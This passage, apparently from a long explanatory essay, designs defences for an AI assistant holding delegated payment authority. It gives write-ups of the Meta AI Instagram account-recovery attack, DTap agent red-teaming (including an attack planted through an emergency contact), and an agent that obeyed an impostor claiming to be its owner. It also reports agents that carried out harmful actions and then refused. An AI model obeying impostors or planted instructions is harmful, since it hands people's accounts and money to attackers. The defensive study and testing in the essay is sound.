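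Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the company's count of victims an upper bound because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the real owners. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that about 34,000 accounts were affected, according to internal documents. Attackers breached 20,000 of them and changed more than 3,500 usernames. One victim was the Obama White House account, which had posted nothing since 2017, so its owners were unlikely to notice a login problem.

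Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity again. It promised to fix the faulty check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes. Some users reported that takeovers continued that week, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* (2026). Meta notified users on 19 June, according to the Maine filing.

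### A persuaded chatbot or a broken check

The first press report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, presented the case as a chatbot handing accounts to anyone who asked. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot to* called it a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without permission to do something gets a helper with that permission to do it for them.

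Meta says in its letter that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug in a separate code path kept the system from properly verifying that the email address belonged to the account. The system therefore sent the reset link to a stranger's address when it should have rejected the request.

The published exchanges partly support Meta's version, because the attackers hardly had to persuade the chatbot. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the attack barely counted as a prompt injection, which means slipping a model instructions that override its own. But Meta's letter includes no code or logs and doesn't explain why the chatbot would accept an unfamiliar address, so it remains unclear how much of the fault lay with the model.

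Both versions point to the same safeguard, a fixed comparison with the address on record. If a stranger talked the chatbot into sending the link, that comparison would have blocked it. If the code path was at fault, the comparison itself failed. Meta's version is more worrying for a designer because it means the company had already placed the check outside the model. The check also has to cover every route to a password reset, and the system should refuse the reset if the check returns no result.

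A fixed check protects an account from a careless employee as well as from a model that is easily tricked. Replacing Meta's chatbot with a person would not have been enough. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* claims that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity, but according to Clorox, human agents at its help desk failed to do that.

A strict comparison would also turn away owners who have lost their old mailbox. That is a real drawback, since Meta told Isaac and Tan that its AI support had raised successful recoveries of hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by 30 per cent in a year. The system could offer these owners a slower route that notifies the old address and allows several days for an objection. Jane Wong, a security researcher, lost her account after a day of reset attempts that she knew about, according to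 Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*. She might have kept it if she had been able to block the reset during a waiting period.

### Whether two-factor authentication held

Reports conflict on whether the attack worked against two-factor authentication (2FA), a form of MFA that requires exactly two proofs. The Decoder says the attackers bypassed it entirely. Meta says they could log in only if the owner had not turned on 2FA.

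The evidence favours Meta. The hackers who released the video also said their method failed on protected accounts, according to Krebs on Security, and they had little reason to play down what they could do. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that attackers had triggered password resets on accounts with 2FA but had not taken them over. Most likely, the tool reset those passwords and the attackers then could not get past the login screen.

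Meta's total doesn't help settle the question because the company counted only accounts without 2FA. That leaves out any account that someone lost despite using 2FA.

If Meta is right, the chatbot couldn't waive the protection that held. At Clorox, the help desk could reset both the password and the second proof of identity, and it allegedly did so for the caller.

### Dividing the work

The traveller's assistant can follow the same principle. The model talks to people, looks up hospitals and gathers evidence. A separate program, here called the gatekeeper, holds the list of substitutes, runs the clock and has the only credentials that can move money. To make a payment, the model fills in a form identifying the row of the list, the payee and the amount. The gatekeeper compares the form with its records and either authorizes that payment or refuses it.

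The gatekeeper must collect the decisive evidence itself. If the form had a box for "callback passed", an impostor would only have to persuade the model to tick it. Instead, the gatekeeper should send a one-time code to the husband's recorded number and compare the reply with the code it sent. The model can relay the reply, but the gatekeeper never shows it the correct code.

The model should still be able to stop an action on its own judgement. If the hotel reports that the traveller is at breakfast, the model can tell the gatekeeper to hold a payment. It can't tell the gatekeeper to shorten a wait or accept a new payee. An impostor who persuades the model can then cause a delay, but the one-day limit on freezes prevents an endless one.

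The gatekeeper moves through seven states. Each state determines what the assistant may pay, whatever the model believes at the time.

| State | What brings it about | What the assistant may pay |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The traveller is in charge | What she approved before leaving |
| Claim received | Somebody asks for something she didn't approve | The same |
| Contact attempted | The gatekeeper has logged the claim, and the assistant is trying to reach her and the people on her list | The same |
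| Notice sent | She hasn't answered, and a substitute whose row covers the request has passed the identity check | The same |
| Waiting | The last notice has gone out | The same |
| Limited authority | The wait has ended, her silence meets the condition in the row, and nobody has objected | Also payments in the substitute's row, with a separate permission for each |
| Returned to principal | She answers and proves who she is | Nothing more on the substitute's orders |

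A valid objection in any of the middle states cancels the claim. Once the traveller has read the log and confirmed or changed her list, the gatekeeper goes back to normal.

The gatekeeper has to save its state where the model can't alter it. Otherwise an impostor can start over in a new conversation, as the false Chris did with Ash. With a gatekeeper, the claim, the failed attempts and the deadline would carry over to the new conversation. Two claims made at the same time can have separate deadlines, but they must share one spending limit.

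### Permissions that name both the principal and the agent

Designers can build some of this with OAuth 2.0, a widely used framework that lets one program use an account at another service without knowing the owner's password. The program presents a token, a digital pass that defines what the program may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another, including one that permits less.

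The specification distinguishes impersonation tokens from delegation tokens. With an impersonation token, the service can't tell the assistant from the traveller. With a delegation token, the assistant keeps its own identity, and the token typically names the traveller as the subject and the assistant as the actor. The bank could then refuse to let an assistant change the traveller's phone number, even though she can change it herself. The log would also show which of them made each payment. The specification doesn't require the server that issues tokens to name both, so a designer has to ask for this.

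A token request can also name the service and the permitted actions, while the server that issues the token decides how long it lasts. Every action in the request applies at every service in it, so it is easy to request too many rights. A token for two actions at three services grants six rights, and the traveller may have wanted the assistant to have only two. The gatekeeper should request a separate token for each payment.

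Withdrawing permission is harder than granting it. Under the specification, cancelling the original token doesn't automatically cancel a token obtained in exchange for it, although a particular system may add this. If the traveller wakes up and ends her husband's authority, an earlier token could therefore keep working until it expires. A five-minute token could be misused for much less time than one that lasts until the end of her trip. For the same reason, the gatekeeper should keep any refresh token, which can produce new access tokens while the owner is away, out of the model's reach.

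The standard parts also don't yet work together well for AI agents. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to show, across different kinds of token, who is acting for whom. His proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard. The traveller's case is harder than usual because it involves three parties: she owns the money, her husband gives the order and the assistant carries it out. Until a standard covers this, the gatekeeper can record the husband's part in its own log.

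### Approval on a separate device

An agent can also ask for approval on a device that the claimant doesn't control. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA; Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which a request starts on one device and the user approves it on another.

Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow* explains one version step by step:

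1. The program that wants permission sends a request to an authorisation server, which replies with a reference number.
2. The user proves who she is through a separate route, such as her phone.
3. Meanwhile, the program keeps asking the server for the result. The server answers that the request is still pending or, once she has approved, sends the tokens.

Silence never counts as approval in this procedure. A traveller who is merely busy can approve a payment with a tap, so the gatekeeper doesn't need a substitute. If she is unconscious, the request stays pending and the gatekeeper has to follow her fallback chain. It can use the same method to get her husband's approval on his own phone.

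The approval screen, like a message with a one-time code, should state what the person is agreeing to. ConnectID (2026), an Australian profile of CIBA for sharing identity details, requires a readable statement of purpose.

Before she leaves, the traveller can sign a mandate for payments she can foresee. It works like the signed messages described earlier, except that she signs a set of limits instead of a single order: this landlord, up to £600, once a month, until day 30. A payment service that supports such mandates can check the signature and the limits itself. Even someone who controlled both the assistant and the gatekeeper couldn't use that mandate to pay anyone else. She needs a way to tell the payment service if she cancels the mandate, because the signature would still look valid.

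### The hospital message from an impostor

This example takes the hospital message through all seven states. The traveller has the list described earlier and has also approved paying up to £1,000 to any hospital that confirms through its public switchboard that it is treating her. All times and amounts are illustrative.

The impostor has stolen the husband's phone and can unlock it, and the couple's code words are in its notes. He has also waited until the traveller is on an eleven-hour flight.

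| Time | State | What happens and which messages go out | Permission granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 13:00 | Normal, then claim received | An email in the sister's name asks for £800 for a hospital. The sister's row allows no payments. The assistant replies, "I can't pay this on your request. Which hospital is she in?" | None |
| 13:02 | Contact attempted | The assistant calls and writes to the traveller, her husband, her sister and the hotel she is due at that night. The sister is at work and doesn't answer. The thief answers the husband's phone and supports the story. The hospital won't say whether she is a patient. | None |
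| 18:00 | Notice sent | The "husband" asks for £600 to be sent to his own account, which the traveller has paid before. He passes the callback and gives a code word. The gatekeeper writes to all the traveller's recorded contacts, the hotel, the sister and the solicitor: "Your husband has asked for £600 to be sent to his account. It will go at 18:05 on Wednesday unless you reply 'stop'." | None |
| 18:05 | Waiting | The last notice has gone out, and the 24 hours begin. | None |
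| 23:40 | Waiting, with the payment on hold | The traveller lands, reads the notice and replies "stop". | None |
| Wednesday 00:30 | Returned to principal | She calls from the hotel's front desk and gives her own code word. She suspends her husband's row until he has a new phone. | Her husband's authority never began |

The model might have believed the whole story by ten past one, because the "husband" had confirmed what the "sister" said, but that would have made no difference to the money. The identity check also failed, since the thief had both the phone and the code words, but he couldn't stop the notice from reaching her.

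If she had been on a three-day trek instead of a flight, her veto would have come too late. The sister could still have paused the payment when she finished work and saw the notice, because she knew she hadn't written the first email. If the sister and the solicitor had both missed the notice, the thief would have got £600 and could have gone on to take up to £2,000 in total. The earlier formula for the waiting period included the chance that an impostor has captured every channel, and here the spending limit caps the loss if that happens.

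### The same message from the real sister

Now suppose the accident happened. The sister is at the hospital, writing from a borrowed tablet, and the husband still has his phone.

| Time | State | What happens and which messages go out | Permission granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 13:00 | Normal, then claim received | The same email arrives, and the assistant sends the same reply. | None |
| 13:02 | Contact attempted | The assistant makes the same calls. The sister answers on her recorded number, names the hospital and asks its billing office to expect a call. | None |
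| 14:15 | Contact attempted | The gatekeeper dials the hospital's public switchboard. The billing office confirms that it is treating her and gives the payment details for an £800 deposit. | One payment of £800 to the hospital, under the traveller's own instruction |
| 18:00 | Notice sent | The husband asks the assistant to pay £600 to the usual landlord. He passes the callback and gives a code word. The same people get a notice with the landlord's name and the deadline. | None |
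| 18:05 | Waiting | The 24 hours begin. The assistant tries the traveller again that evening and the next morning. | None |
| Wednesday 18:05 | Limited authority | Nobody has objected, and she has been silent for more than a day. | One payment of £600 to the landlord's recorded account, valid for five minutes |
| Friday 10:00 | Returned to principal | She wakes, calls from the ward and gives her code word. The gatekeeper sends her the log and tells her husband that his authority has ended. | The remaining £1,400 is no longer available to him |

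The hospital gets its deposit that afternoon, although the sister never had the authority to order it. She helped by getting a real hospital to confirm a real patient, which the impostor couldn't do. If the billing office had refused to speak to an AI agent, the deposit would have had to wait unless the husband paid it himself.

That deposit is also the least protected payment in the example. The gatekeeper can ensure that the call goes to the hospital's public number, but the model has to judge what the person on the line says. A misunderstanding could cost the traveller up to £1,000, which is why she set a separate limit on the deposit.

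The rent payment had to wait longer than the husband's row alone requires. The traveller had been silent for a day by Wednesday at 13:02, but the first messages to her had not mentioned rent, so the gatekeeper counted the 24 hours from the notice that did.

### What the gatekeeper can't fix

The gatekeeper will strictly apply the record it has, even if that record is wrong. If the traveller mistypes her husband's number, the callback goes to a stranger. If a hacker has already replaced the address on an Instagram account, a check that compares addresses will accept the hacker and reject the owner. The traveller has to confirm the details with each person before she leaves, and the gatekeeper has to treat any later change to them as a risky action too.

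A compromised device is harder to deal with, as the husband's phone showed. *CIBA Push Device Binding* (Bandyopadhayaya, 2026), a July draft, connects CIBA to a proposed system for registering approval devices and attesting to them, which means each device provides evidence of what it is. That could help keep out an unregistered or imitation device, but it won't detect a thief who has the genuine one and knows the PIN. The gatekeeper itself should run under an account that the assistant can't log in to, because an intruder who can edit the list doesn't need to deceive anyone.

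Some requests will also be ones nobody foresaw. Suppose the hospital wants to move the traveller to a rehabilitation clinic that asks for £3,000 in advance. No row covers the clinic, the husband's limit is too low, and the gatekeeper allows no exceptions, however good the model's reason. The assistant can explain the problem to the husband and the solicitor, ask the clinic to accept a later payment, and find out what a court would need to appoint someone. The husband can also pay the clinic with his own money and ask his wife to repay him when she recovers, which an impostor is unlikely to offer.

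## Testing the chain and undoing a takeover

Meta also had a check on new email addresses, but it said a bug kept the check from working. The traveller can't tell from her list whether her arrangement has a similar flaw. She needs to have people try to get past it and to find out whether her real husband can get through. In 2019, Princeton University researchers tested American phone companies in a similar way.

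### Fifty requests to move a phone number

Customers who lose a phone ask their carrier for a SIM swap, which moves their number to a new SIM card. Attackers use the same process to take over someone else's number. Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, tested how five US carriers handled such requests. They invented ten identities, opened a prepaid account for each at every carrier, and used each phone for at least a week to give it a history. Between May and July 2019, research assistants called customer service, said the SIM card seemed faulty and asked to move the number to a new card.

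The callers played an attacker who started with only the customer's name and phone number. They all used the same script. If they couldn't answer a question, they gave a wrong answer or said they had forgotten. They noted every check the carrier applied. When a swap seemed to have worked, the researchers made test calls on both phones to confirm it.

| Carrier | Numbers moved, out of 10 | Check the caller passed |
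|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Last payment (8 calls), recently dialled numbers (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recently dialled numbers (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recently dialled numbers (9), last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | None |
| US Mobile | 3 | None |

The carriers moved 39 of the 50 numbers. In 30 of those calls, passing one check was enough, even if the caller had already failed others. The two checks that callers passed both relied on facts an attacker can create, for example by making a payment into the victim's account. In the other nine calls, staff moved the number although the caller had passed no check, and the carriers' systems didn't stop them. Some staff also gave hints, including an AT&T agent who told the caller whether his guesses at a date were getting closer.

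A determined attacker might have done even better, because the callers didn't fake their caller ID, ask for a manager or try to charm anyone. But ten calls per carrier is a small sample. A carrier that gave in only 74 per cent of the time would still transfer all ten numbers in about one in 20 such tests. The researchers tried just three contract accounts, too few to say much about them. Since every caller was playing an impostor, the audit doesn't show how often the same checks turned away real customers.

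The researchers controlled every number they tried to move, so nobody outside the study lost service. They told the carriers about the results in July 2019, and T-Mobile replied in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers.

### The rules that followed

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, later adopted rules against this fraud. The FCC (2023) told carriers to identify customers securely before moving a number and to notify customers immediately of any such request. It delayed several parts of the rules indefinitely. In July 2024, three days before the deadline for complying with the rest, it suspended that deadline until the federal budget office finished a review, according to tlp.law's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024).

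The FCC announced on 17 November 2026 that the revised rules were in effect, and carriers have until 17 December to comply, according to National Law Review's *FCC SIM Swap and Port-Out Fraud Compliance Deadline Set for Dec. 17* (2026). This comes more than seven years after the Princeton calls. Carriers will have to let customers lock their numbers for free. LexBlog notes that if a customer reports fraud, the carrier must investigate promptly and give her documents about it. She could show these to a bank that still believes she sent the messages from her number.

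It is hard to tell how much has improved since the audit. T-Mobile says successful SIM swaps against its customers have fallen by more than 99 per cent since 2022 (EconoTimes, *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks*). SIM-swap complaints to the FBI, which cover all carriers, fell by only about a tenth between 2023 and 2025, from 1,075 to 971. Both figures may be right, since they cover different companies and years. Repeating the audit would provide better evidence than either.

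### Testing the traveller's assistant

The traveller's family can copy most of the Princeton design, using a test account with a few pounds in it. They should also include an equal number of trials by genuine substitutes who try as hard as the impostors, which the audit lacked. A husband who knows it is a test may give up at the first refusal, or he may have his phone and code words ready. Some of his trials should therefore start with a realistic problem, such as a lost phone. The assistant shouldn't know which trials are which.

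| Trial | What the testers do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor | A friend poses as the husband, first from a fixed script and then with any story they like. In some trials the friend has his phone. | The friend gets nothing without the phone. With it, the traveller gets a notice in time to object. |
| Genuine substitute | The husband asks for something his row allows, sometimes from a borrowed phone. | He gets it, or the assistant offers him another proof or the reviewer. |
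| Notice channels disabled | Testers block the traveller's phone, then her email, then every channel she has. | The sister or solicitor sees the notice and can pause the payment. |
| Fresh channel | An impostor who has just failed starts again in a new conversation under the same name. | His failed attempts and any deadline carry over. |

The last trial is the one that Ash, the agent that obeyed a false owner in a new private channel, would have failed. For each trial, the family should record:

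- **False acceptances**, as a share of the impostor trials, and how much money or information each one gave away.
- **False rejections**, as a share of the genuine trials, counting anyone who gave up.
- **Time to a decision**, including the slowest cases as well as the average.
- **Share of notices seen** before the deadline. The recipient should reply with a word from the notice, because a delivery receipt shows only that the message arrived.
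- **Time to reverse**, from the moment somebody discovers the impostor until none of his permissions work.

The results of the test notices can replace a guess in the earlier model of waiting periods. Suppose the family sends them at random times over a month, and the traveller sees half of them within 12 hours. If the model is right, she will miss a quarter of notices during a one-day wait and under 2 per cent during a three-day wait. She may think a one-day wait is acceptable for her usual rent payment but too short for a payment to someone new.

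### What zero failures mean

If each attack independently has the same chance *p* of working, the chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. If *p* were any higher, all *n* attacks would fail less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

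| Trials with no false acceptance | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that at least one of 100 attacks works at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,400 | about 0.13% | 12% |

A family that stops 30 impostors out of 30 has therefore ruled out a very bad arrangement, but a persistent attacker may still be able to beat the one it has. The same arithmetic applies to genuine substitutes, so even if the husband succeeds in all 30 trials, the false rejection rate could still be 10 per cent.

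The bound also covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried. In the study of 46 endpoints, one model resisted a false claim in every trial but obeyed a differently worded one every time. If the software always responds to a script in the same way, 30 repeats of that script amount to a single trial, so the testers should vary the story, the person and the channel.

Repeating a test until it shows no failures also makes the bound meaningless. An arrangement that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 21 per cent chance of passing 30 trials in a row. If the testers run five such rounds and report only the best, the chance that they can report a round with no failures rises to 70 per cent. They should report every round, and restart the count whenever they change the model, its instructions or the list.

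### What software can test

Software can run thousands of trials, while a family might manage 30. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Testers can reset a simulation to any saved starting point, replay an attack exactly and run many tests at once. An attacking agent varies the wording of its messages and where it plants them, then revises the attacks that fail.

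A separate program inspects the result, for example by checking whether an unauthorised payment went through. Reading the agent's reply wouldn't be enough, because some agents often carried out a harmful action and then refused.

One of the attacks targets an emergency contact. It leads the agent to a to-do list that includes updating the contact and sending that contact a deposit. Each item looks harmless, but an agent that does both pays the attacker. The traveller's gatekeeper should block the update, since no row lets anyone change a contact.

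The full set has 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 are attacks and the rest are ordinary jobs that test whether an agent is still useful. Attacks hidden in third-party material worked 55.7 per cent of the time against agents built with Google's development kit, the most vulnerable group. More than 25 per cent of attacks worked even against Anthropic's Claude Code, the most resistant system. An ordinary fraudster would probably succeed less often, because the researchers had refined the attacks against another agent beforehand. Chen and colleagues also found that safety instructions in the prompt gave only limited protection, and they recommend controls outside the model.

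The family still has to test the chain with the people involved, because a simulation can't show whether the husband will remember his code word, whether the sister checks her phone at work, or whether the hotel's night clerk will take a message upstairs.

### Freezing the money

If an impostor gets paid, the traveller's bank has to reach the receiving bank before the impostor moves the money. In the United States, an FBI team helps by asking banks to freeze stolen funds. The domestic figures below come from the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, and the totals come from the bureau's annual report. The attempted theft in the international row is the total minus the domestic figure.

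| Transfers in 2025 | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| To other countries | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

The FBI tells victims that "time is of the essence", though these figures don't separate quick reports from slow ones. Its cases show why speed matters. After the Missouri home buyer wired over $1.3 million to a false title company, the FBI had the receiving account frozen. The account's owner was also a fraud victim and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong, so the FBI had to start a second request there. In some account takeovers, thieves send 50 or more payments to different accounts at once, and each account needs its own freeze.

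The Missouri report also protected a city government in Oregon, which wired more than $6 million to the same account the next month. The receiving bank already knew about the fraud and questioned the payment, and the sending bank was able to recall it.

A late report can still be worth making. In August 2025 another pair of home buyers lost over $449,000, and their lawyers made no progress with the receiving bank. When the FBI asked the bank, the whole sum was still in the account.

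The traveller shouldn't assume that she would get 58 per cent of her money back. That figure is the share of money frozen in cases the FBI pursued, where the average attempted theft was about $298,000. Frozen money also hasn't yet been returned. If she used 58 per cent in the earlier waiting formula, the best wait for a £2,000 payment would fall from 4.6 days to 2.9, which would be reckless for a payment the FBI may never hear about.

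Her assistant should call her bank at once and ask it to recall the payment. The FBI also advises victims to request a letter of indemnity, which protects the receiving bank if it returns the money. Her bank will need the amount, the time and both account numbers, so the gatekeeper should keep these in its log.

### Undoing everything else

While the bank traces the money, the assistant and the people on the list can work through four steps:

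1. **Freeze.** The gatekeeper stops new payments and changes to contact details, and cancels any claim that is still waiting.
2. **Revoke permissions.** Someone logs the impostor out of every account and cancels each token separately. They also remove any passkeys, mail-forwarding rules, payees and guardians he added.
3. **Restore contact details.** They use a copy that predates the takeover, because the current record may contain the impostor's number.
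4. **Tell the people who relied on him.** The assistant contacts them through details already on record.

If the impostor controls the traveller's phone number, she should recover it before changing any passwords, then recover her email, then the accounts that depend on them. If she reset her bank password while the impostor still had her number, he might receive the verification code. Lee and colleagues examined 145 websites and found 17 on which someone who controlled only the phone number could take over certain accounts.

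The notice in the fourth step should specify what was false and when. If a thief has used the husband's phone, it might read, "Please ignore anything from my husband's number between 1 p.m. on Tuesday and 12:30 a.m. on Wednesday. Did you send or tell the person using it anything?" She needs to ask because the log records only what went through the assistant. A friend may have lent the thief money, or the hotel may have given him her room number. She can replace any code words and passwords he has learned, but if he has her room number, she may have to change rooms.

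### Returning authority to the principal

An impostor can also pretend to be the returning traveller, so a message like "I'm awake, please lift the freeze" needs checking too. As with a pause, the assistant can end her husband's authority on weak evidence. But before it lifts a freeze or lets her change the list, it should speak to her through a second channel and ask for her code word.

She may be awake but still too ill to deal with money. The assistant can immediately give her back the power to stop payments and leave the rest until she asks for it. It shouldn't hand the decisions back to her husband in the meantime unless she agrees or his row applies again.

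When she is ready, she should go through the log with him. A payment he properly made under his row stands, even if she would have chosen differently, because the landlord was entitled to rely on it. She can cancel unfinished arrangements, replace the code words he used and correct any limit that caused trouble.

The family can rehearse all this before the traveller leaves. A tester takes over the test account, changes the phone number, adds a payee and obtains a token, and then somebody raises the alarm. Timing should continue after the freeze until the tester has tried each of his old permissions and found that none works, and the traveller has regained control.
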